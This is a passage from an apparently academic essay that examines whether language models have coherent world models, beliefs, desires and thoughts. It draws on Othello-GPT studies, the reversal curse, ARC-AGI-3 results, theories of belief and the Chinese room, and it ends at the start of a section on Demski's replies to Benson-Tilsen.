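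The compression test is strict, however. The model counts as allowing a turn if it gives the turn a probability above 1%, so a small change in probability near that threshold can change whether the turn counts as allowed. The random-drive model's success with detours suggests that a system can fail this test quite often and still find its way.

Vafa and colleagues got similarly mixed results in other tests. An Othello network trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, while one trained on championship games failed to group most pairs of openings that lead to the same board. They also gave large language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved all the puzzles whose clues fixed the seating, but it scored only 0.21 for compression, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are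 weak evidence about current ones.

### From orbits to forces

A model might follow the rules of its training task faithfully and still be unable to use what it learned for anything else. In 2025 some of the same researchers tested this. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examined a model's inductive bias, meaning the way it generalises from a few examples. They trained a model further on many small sets of invented questions whose answers depended only on the state of the world, and looked at its answers in new cases. For worlds with a finite number of states, they measured

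respect for state = P(same answer | same state)

separation of states = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A model that has learned the world in question should score highly on both.

Their main example was planetary motion. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would go by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to problems Kepler's method can't handle. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to give the gravitational force on a planet, and used software to search for a short formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law is

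F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the software found F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out the distance altogether. It found a different formula for each of the five samples. When a simple method had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the same software recovered Newton's law every time.

They also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all advanced models in mid-2025. Each model received a planet's positions with a few correct force values and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, so the models had to recognise the problem before any knowledge of Newtonian physics could help them.

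On Othello, the transformer's top move was legal 99.9% of the time, but its pretraining hadn't given it a tendency to generalise by board position. It scored 0.70 for respecting states and 0.62 for separating them, against 0.71 and 0.84 for an untrained network. It tended to confuse boards on which the same next moves were legal. Pretraining had still given it useful information about the board. After further training on which colour had more discs, it answered correctly 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network that had not been pretrained to predict moves.

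Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits partly to the way the network received its data. The original experiment turned each coordinate into one of 7,000 tokens, and before training the network had no information about which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. A probe of its learned tokens recovered the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. Given 100 past positions, the new network encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. When they gave it only the last two, it encoded the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.999.

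A standard approximation for motion under a force makes this less surprising:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

With only two positions, the network needs something like the acceleration to predict the third. With a hundred, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, and Liu and colleagues found that this gave better long-range predictions. So transformers can learn either model, depending on what the prediction task requires. However, Liu and colleagues used probes to look for forces. They didn't show that the network could apply Newton's law to a new task, an ability that was missing in the 2025 experiment.

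### A patchwork that works

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found that the network Othello-GPT works out the board with many separate rules, each covering a small area. Under one rule, if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the network leans towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is wrong in some positions, and later layers correct the result. Some neurons respond mostly to the move number, which helps the network predict legal moves because corners are rarely legal early in the game.

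Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the network has only this collection of rules, but they couldn't rule out that it also has a single compact algorithm. Readers replied that the two are hard to tell apart. An ordinary program for checking moves would also look like many small local checks if a computer ran them all at once. The obvious way to work out the board is to replay the game, which takes up to 60 steps in sequence. The network has only eight layers, so it can't do that.

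The patchwork leaves some errors. Cao and colleagues found that the network's probability of making an illegal move rises as the game goes on, to about 7% near the end. But Othello networks trained on random games also did well on the compression and distinction tests. A system can therefore track a world coherently without storing that world's rules compactly. The separate rules it has learned only have to agree with one another in the cases it encounters. They are less likely to agree when the task changes, which fits what Vafa and colleagues found in 2025.

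### The reversal curse

Language models also sometimes fail to connect two versions of the same fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could name a given celebrity's parent 79% of the time, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When given the parent's name and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. They also trained models on invented facts, such as who had composed a certain piece. The models learned to name the piece when given the person, but not the reverse.

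This is what one would expect from Worden's table. Training makes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" more probable after a question about Tom Cruise's mother, but it doesn't automatically make "Tom Cruise" more probable after a question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. But Berglund and colleagues also found that models can work out the reverse when the original statement is in the prompt, so the failure is in connecting facts stored in the weights. People show a smaller difference of the same kind. Most can name the letter after Q much faster than the letter before it.

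Later work suggests that the problem depends on how models learn. LLaDA, a 2025 language model trained to fill in missing words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one, did better than GPT-4o at giving the previous line of a poem. The celebrity questions are now a poor test because so many articles about the reversal curse say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

### Systems that act

When a system acts, the results can reveal gaps in its model of the world that questioning it would not. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is still unclear whether language models have stable dispositions to act.

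In the November 2025 exchange, the commenter cited Pokémon and AI Village as signs that models still struggled with integration. Anthropic had reported in February of that year that an older Claude model couldn't leave the house where Pokémon begins, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten three of the game's eight gym leaders. In AI Village that year, agents raised about $2,000 for charity but needed a lot of help.

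Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes a mistake that Gemini 2.5 Pro made while playing Pokémon Blue. A thirsty guard blocks the road, and the player has to buy him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the guard wants tea instead. Gemini spent many hours looking for the tea, which doesn't exist in the original. The model had accurate information about both games but applied a detail from the remake to the original. It eventually finished the game.

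Systems have since become much better at games they can't have read about. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out the rules and how to win. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

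A system that does well on these games must combine what it learns from separate moves and use the result to choose further moves, which is much of what the commenter thought was missing. It would be hard to do this with stored phrases about other games. But the games are small worlds with fixed rules, and developers may have trained on similar ones after the test came out, so high scores don't show that the same system could keep an accurate picture of a city for a year. Still, citing Claude's wanderings in Pokémon as evidence of a general inability to integrate information means relying on old systems.

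### Whose world model is it?

On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness, which is the program around it that builds its prompts, calls tools and keeps track of its state. The ARC Prize Foundation got the 62.7% score with a standard harness it uses to compare models. The harness for the 99.9% score used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, which is the text available to it at each step.

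Even if the thinker is only the model, 62.7% isn't clearly the fairer figure, because the standard harness also contributes to it. A language model keeps no memory of its own from one call to the next, so it can't play a long game unless another program stores what has happened.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and always consults it. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and so is part of his mind. By the same reasoning, notes that a language model writes and later relies on could be part of its world model. This would fit Chalmers's view that we talk to an entity tied to the memory of a conversation.

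However, it matters what the harness contributes. If Otto's nurse filled the notebook with directions she had worked out, he would reach the museum in large part because she understood the city. Gemini's harness in Pokémon kept a map of the areas it had explored, so a programmer's code helped fit the places together. A harness that only selects or shortens what the model has already found out is more like the notes Otto writes himself. If OpenAI's features work like that, the gap between the two scores suggests that the model was losing information it had discovered. The larger system would then have a better world model than the model alone by Marcus's definition, which requires a world model to be persistent.

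### How much coherence is enough

People's world models are patchy too. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe, people tended to place San Diego west of Reno, although it is further east. They apparently relied on the rule that cities in California are west of cities in Nevada. That rule works for most pairs of cities, much as Othello-GPT's rules work for most positions. We still take people who make this mistake to have thoughts about San Diego.

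This is a good reply to anyone who treats a single inconsistency as proof that a model represents nothing, but it is less convincing as a defence of the taxi model. Someone who knew Manhattan well enough to find the shortest route 97% of the time would hardly get lost after one wrong turn. A person who learns from a map that she was wrong about Reno can also use the correction the next time she plans a drive. A correction in a prompt may guide a language model for the rest of the conversation, but it does not change the model's weights.

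Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats understanding as a matter of degree. He holds that a system understands some property of a thing if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, connects reliably to the thing, and supports good predictions. A system that has only memorised its data does not understand in this sense. He proposes that deep learning systems often do understand, but that their understanding is "fractured", meaning that they work well in many separate areas without a small set of principles to unite them. His examples come from neural networks in general, and he warns that whether language models understand language and whether this gives them a model of the world are separate questions.

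The argument that a model's states are about Baghdad requires only enough coherence among those states for their errors to be about the same city. The claim that models have a good world model requires much more. The model would have to treat different descriptions of the same situation alike and apply what it knows to new tasks. The Othello networks trained on random games meet the first condition better than the second. The largest systems' results on ARC-AGI-3 are encouraging on both conditions, but they measure success at the games and don't directly test for a single underlying model.

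Coherence is mostly irrelevant to Benson-Tilsen's claim about forming concepts. Kepler's account of the orbits was coherent and very accurate, and he could have kept improving it without arriving at Newton's law of gravity. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the network came to encode forces only after the researchers had restricted it to two positions, which they did because they already knew Newton's laws.

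## Beliefs, desires and thinking

A map of Iraq has content about Baghdad but no beliefs about it. A satnav is a little closer to having beliefs, because it uses its stored map to choose turns on the way to a hospital, but few people would say it wants to get there. Theories of belief and desire are attempts to explain what the map and the satnav lack.

A simple case helps to compare them. An aid worker has to meet an official at Iraq's health ministry. She asks an AI agent, here a language model that can use a web browser, which city the ministry is in. It answers "Baghdad" and then books her a flight there rather than to Basra. Does it believe that the ministry is in Baghdad?

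### Four theories of belief

Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, think that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best rational sense of its behaviour. The agent's answer and booking make sense together if it believes that the ministry is in Baghdad and wants to get the aid worker there. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) reports Dennett's view that such attributions count only if they explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. This rules out saying that a thermometer believes it is cold, because we can explain a thermometer without beliefs. But nobody could predict the booking by working through billions of weights.

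For dispositionalists, a belief is a set of tendencies. Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. One booking is therefore not enough to show that an agent believes the ministry is in Baghdad. The agent should also tend to choose a hotel there and send the ministry's letters there. Eric Schwitzgebel adds tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised on learning that the ministry is somewhere else. On his view, a system with all the other tendencies but no experiences would be a borderline case of a believer.

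For an agent to believe that the ministry is in Baghdad, representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske require it to have an internal state that represents the ministry as being there and has the right causal role. Suppose the agent's answer came from the model, but a programmer had written a separate rule sending every traveller with business at an Iraqi ministry to Baghdad. The answer and the booking would match, though no single state had guided both. A researcher could test whether one state guides both by editing the state behind the answer and checking whether the booking also changes.

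Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states, so being made of silicon doesn't rule out having one. To count as a belief about where the ministry is, the agent's state would have to come from evidence about the ministry, change if the agent read that the ministry had moved, and combine with the goal of getting the aid worker to her meeting. Many representationalists are also functionalists, but a functionalist needn't suppose that each belief is a separate state inside the system.

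### Stable enough to have desires?

All four theories connect belief to what a system does or would do. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore ask separately whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that the models represent the world, but consider the evidence inconclusive on whether they have stable dispositions.

They don't think it matters much that most models act only by producing text. A person who did nothing but send messages could still have beliefs and desires. One of their examples is a study of the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously been the player receiving offers. Coding agents provide better evidence, because they pursue a goal over many steps, breaking a task into parts,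 running tests and changing their plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a function is broken and wants to fix it.

Goldstein and Levinstein list several complications in attributing beliefs and desires to a language model agent. Its goals come from the user's prompt, and each session typically starts with no memory of the last. These seem weak reasons to deny that it has them, since an employee also gets many of her goals from a manager, and someone with severe amnesia still believes that Paris is in France. A more serious possibility is that the agent's behaviour comes from competing influences, including pretraining, post-training and the instructions in its prompt, with no consistent set of goals behind it.

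They take the threat of instability most seriously. A slight change in the wording of a request can change a model's behaviour a lot, which makes it hard to see the behaviour as serving one goal. They suggest two replies. Each session may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or there may be a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and the model tells different users different things without believing them all.

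Each reply has a drawback. If agents are too short-lived, their beliefs and desires predict very little, although a coding session that lasts for hours is probably long enough. Almost any answer could be an attempt to please someone, so the hypothesis that the model wants to please the user needs independent support, such as evidence of an internal state that tracks what the user wants to hear.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more confident about systems that add memory and planning to a language model. They discuss Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. A program records each agent's observations as sentences, picks out the important ones and gives them to a language model, which plans the agent's day. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their suggestions.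 Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires according to all viable interpretationist theories and all viable dispositionalist theories that don't require conscious experience.

On one view, an agent's belief is a sentence in its memory file. On its own, that sentence is no more a belief than a mark on a map is. It is a candidate for one because the program keeps giving it to a language model, which takes it into account when planning. So the believer, if there is one, is the whole agent and not the language model inside it.

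### From answering to believing

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a more direct argument in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). As Millière and Buckner summarise it, the argument doesn't depend on any evidence about a model's internal workings:

1. People have a reliable everyday practice of recognising when someone has answered a question, and by its standards chatbots answer questions.
2. Answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions.
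3. So our justification for saying that a chatbot answered is also a justification for saying that it has beliefs and intentions.

If this argument works, the aid worker had all the evidence she needed once the agent answered her. But the two premises may rely on different senses of "answer". A recorded voice that tells callers the time answers their question in a loose sense, but it has no beliefs about the time. A sceptic will deny that chatbots answer questions in the stricter sense that the second premise requires.

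The computer scientist Murray Shanahan is such a sceptic. According to *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (van Dijk, 2025), he thinks that asking a model for the capital of the Netherlands only amounts to asking which word is likely to come next, given the statistics of its training text. Van Dijk replies, in effect, that Shanahan commits the redescription fallacy by mistaking the training objective for everything the model does.

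Cappelen and Dever could point out that a chatbot, unlike the recording, can explain its answer, respond to objections and apply the answer to a new problem. This difference is real, but the evidence for belief is then the wider pattern of behaviour, so the argument is close to interpretationism and has the same problem of instability.

### Measuring belief

Economists can measure how confident a person is by paying her for accurate forecasts. Suppose she announces a confidence of x in some claim and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her real confidence is c, she expects to receive

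c(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − c)(1 − x²)

This is largest when x = c, so someone who wants money does best by being honest. The method fails for a language model unless the model wants the money, and whether models want anything is part of the dispute.

Counting how often a model gives an answer is also an unreliable measure of its confidence. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that settings controlled by the user distort this measure. One of these is temperature, a number T that divides the model's scores before they become probabilities. If "Baghdad" scores 2 points more than "Basra" and no other answer is possible, the model outputs "Baghdad" 88% of the time at T = 1, 98% at T = 0.5 and 73% at T = 2. The scores are the same in all three cases, and it would be odd if changing the temperature changed how confident the model was in its answer.

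Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that marks claims as true or false. They set four standards for calling such a state belief-like, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What the internal state must do | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | be mostly right where the model should know the answer | true beliefs should help explain the model's success |
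| Coherence | respect logic and stay the same when someone rephrases a claim | otherwise it is unclear what the model believes |
| Uniformity | be readable in the same way across different subjects | researchers can then use it where they don't know the answer |
| Use | help determine the model's output in the way a belief would | beliefs guide action |

To illustrate use, they describe a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If researchers shifted the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommended the newspaper, this would be evidence that the state had been functioning as a belief.

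No single standard is enough to identify belief. Probes can be accurate on plain statements and still fail on negated ones. In Herrmann and Levinstein's tests on common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when statements were negated. Coherence alone isn't enough either, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be fairly coherent.

Two of the standards, accuracy and uniformity, also reflect what is practical for researchers. Someone taught from false geography books still has beliefs about geography, even though they are inaccurate. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that one could require reasonable beliefs instead, and prefer accuracy partly because it is easier to test. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement too. A person whose brain stored beliefs about cities and plants in quite different ways would still have both. So when truth probes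 fail to carry over from one task to another, this is stronger evidence against a single representation of belief than against belief itself.

The standards also help to interpret inconsistent answers. Suppose the agent says "Baghdad" when the aid worker asks her question formally and "Basra" when she asks it in slang. If the internal state for the ministry's location is the same both times, the state is coherent, and something else must have changed the answer. If the state also changes, it fails the coherence standard. The booking is further evidence, because an agent that says "Basra" but books a flight to Baghdad is behaving as though it believes the ministry is in Baghdad.

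If she says instead that she has heard the ministry is in Basra, a change in the agent's state might be a reasonable response. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open what standards a model's beliefs should meet as they change over time.

### Who would the believer be?

Now suppose the aid worker asks for a story narrated by a schoolboy who thinks that Basra is the capital of Iraq. The model needs a state that represents what the boy thinks. It may also need one that represents the actual capital, for instance so that the boy's teacher can correct him. Both states can influence the text, so both can meet the standard of use. The state about the actual capital does better on the standard of accuracy, because the boy is meant to be wrong. The standards therefore help distinguish the system's beliefs from those of its characters.

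They are less helpful with the chatbot's usual character, the Assistant. Developers try to make the Assistant accurate during post-training, so what it would say nearly always matches what is true. A probe trained on ordinary facts could be detecting either. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where the Assistant lies or repeats a popular mistake.

Another question is whether a belief would belong to the network or to the running instance, which is the network as it processes one conversation. When the aid worker mentions that she leaves on Tuesday, only the instance in her conversation receives this information. If a model can come to believe something during a conversation, the believer has to be the instance or some larger system that includes it. Thousands of instances could then have conflicting beliefs without any one of them being inconsistent.

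### Does thinking require being rational?

Thinking involves more than having beliefs, because a thinker also moves from one thought to another. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue in *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think* (2024) that language models can't be doing this. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, state the argument as follows:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
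2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if it usually makes correct inferences, in which the premises entail or support the conclusion. They defend the first step by arguing that if a supposed thinker never responded correctly to its evidence, it would be better to conclude that it isn't a thinker at all. They accept that rational thinkers make plenty of mistakes. They support the second step by arguing that a model's premises could only be about patterns in text. If it moved from these to a conclusion about Baghdad, it would confuse words with the things they stand for. They concede that the conclusions might also be about words, but then the model would at best be thinking correctly about words.

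Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first step. In their view, a system that reasons badly still makes inferences, even if they are incorrect, and making inferences is a way of thinking, so an irrational system thinks. They argue that this holds on very different theories of inference. For example, a mind can follow a rule of reasoning that is invalid.

This shows that bad reasoning is thinking, but it doesn't fully answer Stoljar and Zhang, who ask what reason we could have to say that a system makes inferences if none of them is good. A teacher can recognise a pupil's mistake in long division because the rest of the working makes sense.

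The second step looks weaker. It assumes that a model's states are only about text, and much of the dispute over content is about whether that is true. Even if it is, text can be evidence about the world. Someone who reads in a newspaper that the ferry will run has good reason to expect it to run if the newspaper is right 90% of the time, and she can expect this without confusing the ferry with the word "ferry".

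### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues also propose that, if language models think, they probably think only by association. In an example they quote, someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and vomits. She later learns that poison in the sauce was to blame, but the smell still makes her feel sick. An association is broken by extinction, in which the two things repeatedly occur apart, or by counterconditioning, in which one of them is paired with a good or bad outcome, but not by evidence.

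They propose a test. If extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a move between two thoughts, and giving reasons can't, the move is probably associative. They then consider the ways people can change a language model:

- More pretraining is a form of extinction. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will stop following "sleep" with "furiously" after enough ordinary text.
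- Training on human ratings is counterconditioning. If raters mark down "that's a stupid question", the model stops writing it.
- Changing the temperature doesn't act directly on any particular move between thoughts, so it isn't relevant to the test.
- Talking to a model may look like giving it reasons. But a reason can move someone only if she believes it, and a model's beliefs would be in its weights, which don't change during a conversation.

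The argument depends mostly on the last claim. They grant that models learn within a conversation, for example by inferring from a few pairs of numbers that y = 2x + 1, and that this doesn't look much like association, but they deny that it involves new beliefs. But people also have short-lived beliefs, such as that their flight leaves from gate 12. And if the believer is the running instance or the whole agent, information in the conversation or a memory file can guide it without any change to the weights.

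Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related argument by the philosopher Grace Helton that a state counts as a belief only if it can change in response to strong evidence. They reply that a model's occurrent representations (those active at a given moment) can change during a conversation, even though the ones stored in its weights can't.

The lutefisk test may count against Gottlieb and colleagues. Suppose the agent reads that the ministry has moved to Basra and changes the booking, then learns that the article was satire and changes it back. The person with the lutefisk couldn't get rid of her nausea so easily. We would expect the agent's behaviour from a system that responds to reasons, and the fact that its weights stay fixed isn't enough to dismiss this evidence. The behaviour doesn't prove inference, though, since a model could have learned associations that produce the same result.

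There may also be no sharp line between association and inference. On Cameron Buckner's theory, judging that a new situation is similar to familiar ones can be a simple form of inference. His example is a group of lions that learned to attack giraffes in a sandy riverbed, where the giraffes get stuck and can't kick. If lions can reason this way, a model that relies on learned similarities could also be reasoning.

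### Thoughts that are active now

Someone may know for years that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq while rarely thinking about it. An occurrent thought is one she is having now. In a language model, the obvious candidates for occurrent thoughts are activations, such as the ones for Texas that circuit tracing found as a model went from a question about Dallas to the answer "Austin". But a state that contributes one small step to an answer may be more like early visual processing in a person than like a thought.

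In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported that models have verbalizable representations, roughly internal states that a model can put into words, and that these show signs of a global workspace. The idea comes from a theory of consciousness by the psychologist Bernard Baars. In this theory, many specialised processes in the brain run separately and unconsciously, but a few contents enter a shared workspace that makes them available to all these processes at once. A person can then report these contents, remember them and use them in planning.

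A state that can be used both to report an answer and to plan what to do next would be a better candidate for an occurrent thought than a state with only one use, because on a functionalist view it has much of the role of a thought. The aid worker's agent would have such a state if it could use the same representation of Baghdad to answer her, choose the flight and notice a conflict with her calendar.

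The finding does not settle whether the model has beliefs, whether its states are about the world, or whether it is conscious. A person can have an occurrent thought without believing it, as when she imagines the ministry in Basra. A state could be available throughout a model and still be about text rather than the world. Global workspace theory is only one theory of consciousness, and some philosophers think that no functional organisation is sufficient for experience.

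### Consciousness and original content

A person's thoughts seem to have original content, which doesn't depend on anyone else's interpretation. The marks on a map of Baghdad have derived content, which depends on the people who make and read the map. Some philosophers think that only conscious states have original content, and that anything else gets its content from them. On this view, if language models aren't conscious, their states are about Baghdad only in the way the map is.

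This view offers an attractive answer to problems like the frog's. Causes and functions may not settle whether the frog's state is about a fly, a dark speck or food, but it seems to each of us that our own thoughts have definite subjects. Supporters can also explain why someone in dreamless sleep still has beliefs, since they can say that those beliefs get their content from the conscious thoughts she would have if she woke and considered the matter.

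But it isn't clear how experience could connect a thought to one particular city. Two people on different planets could have exactly the same experiences, even though one grew up hearing about Baghdad and the other about a perfect duplicate of it. They would seem to be thinking about different cities, and the difference must come from how each is connected to the world. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini raise another difficulty. If an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious.

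John Searle's Chinese room, from his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, is the best-known argument that running a program can't produce a mind. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook that refers to Chinese characters only by their shapes. People pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers that a native speaker might have given. Searle concludes that running a program isn't sufficient for understanding, since the man runs the program and still doesn't understand Chinese.

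According to the systems reply, the man in the Chinese room is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, yet still not understand Chinese. A defender of the reply can insist that there would then be two sets of mental states in one head. That sounds strange, but so does the idea of a man memorising the whole rulebook. In principle, a man could also do a language model's calculations by hand, but with a trillion weights and one multiplication a second, he would need about 32,000 years for each token. It is hard to trust our intuitions about what such a system would understand.

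The robot reply is that the symbols would have meaning if the program controlled a body with cameras and arms. Searle answered that the cameras would only give the man more symbols. This is a good answer if all that matters is what the man can tell from inside the room. But on theories that tie content to causes and selection, he doesn't need to know what the symbols are connected to for them to have meaning, any more than a single neuron does.

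These theories also let someone accept Searle's conclusion that a program isn't sufficient for content and still think that language models have content. On a teleosemantic theory, content depends on history. A network that got its weights by chance would lack content, like Swampman, but a trained model has a history. To rule out content in trained models, Searle's supporters need a further premise, such as that content requires consciousness.

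### Is there anything live behind the text?

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had a different reason for denying that there is a thinker behind a model's text. He wrote that such text is flat in three ways:

- Structurally, it has no "live mental elements" behind it. A person's particular choice of words can reveal the concepts she is using, including where they are confused.
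- Temporally, no mind is carrying out an investigation. Nothing will correct the text, run an experiment, puzzle over a contradiction or come back later with a better idea.
- Socially, nobody can question the thinker or hold it to account, because there is no thinker to take responsibility for what it says.

The structural claim is too strong if it means that nothing inside the model corresponds to the ideas in the text. Researchers have edited internal states that do correspond to them, and the model's answers changed as expected. Benson-Tilsen's own objection is about what produces the concepts, not about states for facts.

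The social claim doesn't show that there is no thinker. Nobody can question the author of an anonymous letter from 1850 or damage her reputation, but someone wrote it. And people can question a chatbot, which will often explain or withdraw what it said. It is much less clear that the chatbot has anything to lose by being wrong, as a person with a reputation does. The essay's practical advice holds even if language models have minds because, as Benson-Tilsen points out, text that a model wrote still isn't the testimony of the person who posts it. One commenter compared posting such text to passing off a ghostwriter's work as one's own.

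The temporal claim has held up least well over time. A commenter reported that GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, wrote code and corrected itself while working on a problem from a science benchmark. The commenter added that a model can also look up information on an obscure topic. GPT-5 learned nothing lasting from the exchange, because nobody updated its weights. Memory files partly make up for this. The agents in Smallville planned each day using what had happened the day before, so a reader could in principle return to such an agent and find that its view had changed.

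Benson-Tilsen didn't accept the example, saying he meant the sort of investigation that ends in new and interesting concepts. An agent could run code, look things up and fix its mistakes without doing this kind of investigation.

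## Forming a concept and acquiring one ready-made

People get some ideas from others and work out some for themselves. In a 2025 written debate, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen uses the word "originary" for ideas that someone gets by producing them. Suppose a girl is laying out buttons in rectangles. Twelve buttons make three rows of four, but seven, eleven or thirteen will only go in a single line. She starts to think of these as the awkward numbers. When a teacher later defines prime numbers, she already has the concept and only needs the word, while the boy next to her gets both from the teacher.

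The girl's idea isn't new, since Greek mathematicians had it more than two thousand years ago. A new idea must be originary, because there is nobody to copy it from, but many originary ideas are old. We usually know what people have told a child, so we can tell whether she formed an old idea herself. A language model's training text covers almost everything, so when a model uses an old idea, we can rarely rule out copying. A fair test therefore needs an idea that is new, or one that someone has removed from the training text, as in Benson-Tilsen's example of angular momentum.

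### The argument that something is missing

The debate was about how soon to expect AGI. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, started with roughly even odds of a rapidly self-improving AI by about the end of the decade, and finished nearer 30%. Benson-Tilsen thought it far less likely. He had made parts of his case two years earlier, in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), where he defined AGI as something that changes the world in the way humanity has, by figuring out how to figure things out. His argument is roughly this:

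1. An AI of that kind would have to get ideas originarily.
2. Children form most of their concepts originarily.
3. Language models mostly take their concepts from text that already contains them.
4. A mind that is good at forming concepts depends on several algorithmic ideas. Evolution found these ideas, and engineers have found few of them.
5. The performance of current models is not strong evidence that they have these ideas. They do badly on really new tasks, need far more data than people do, and generalise in a very different way.
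6. So there is no good reason to expect present methods to produce such a mind soon.

Benson-Tilsen's example of a concept that children form for themselves is the concept of a chair. A toddler has climbed on chairs, fallen off them and watched people sit on them before she connects any of this with a word. But the psychologist Susan Carey argues in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011) that babies are born able to pick out objects and recognise agents with goals. If so, the idea of a chair as an object that people use for sitting comes partly from evolution. Carey also reports that hearing names for objects affects how young children sort things into kinds, though she thinks the names mostly make it easier to use concepts the children could already have. Benson-Tilsen can accept all of this, because he agrees that words matter for thinking and needs only the claim that nobody gives the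 toddler the finished concept.

Text is full of finished concepts but contains very little about how people formed them. Mathematicians usually publish a tidy proof and leave out the false starts, the ideas they dropped after a second, and the habits they relied on to decide which ideas to drop. Benson-Tilsen names George Pólya, Jacques Hadamard and Mikhail Gromov as exceptions who wrote about how they thought. He adds that even a determined effort would leave most of the process unrecorded, because people can't observe it by introspection. A model trained on published mathematics therefore gets hardly any practice in forming concepts, though it gets a great deal in using them.

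Benson-Tilsen compares the feedback in evolution with the feedback developers give a model. If a mutation slightly alters how a brain works, and the effect on the person's thinking takes twenty years to build up, evolution can still select for it, because selection depends on how the whole life goes. Developers give a model most of its feedback on short tasks, so Benson-Tilsen infers that their methods will tend to find abilities that become useful quickly. A concept often takes longer to become useful, since someone may have to work with it for years before it explains much.

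The claim about performance is the most likely to go out of date, because models keep improving. But Benson-Tilsen doesn't need poor results to prove that the ideas are missing. A pile of steel isn't a bridge unless someone has made it one, and he thinks we should likewise assume that the ideas are absent until there is good evidence that they are present. He doesn't think fluent conversation is good evidence. A search engine can display a fine poem after a few keystrokes, and someone who didn't know that a person had written it might conclude that the computer was a poet. When a model succeeds at a task, he thinks we should partly conclude that the task required less general intelligence than we had supposed.

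Demski worried that, on this reasoning, no achievement by a model would ever count as creative, because we would downgrade each task as soon as a model could do it. Benson-Tilsen did name some things he thought models probably wouldn't do in the next few years, such as coming up by themselves with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own. This makes his view testable, although someone still has to judge which concepts are interesting.

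### Demski's replies

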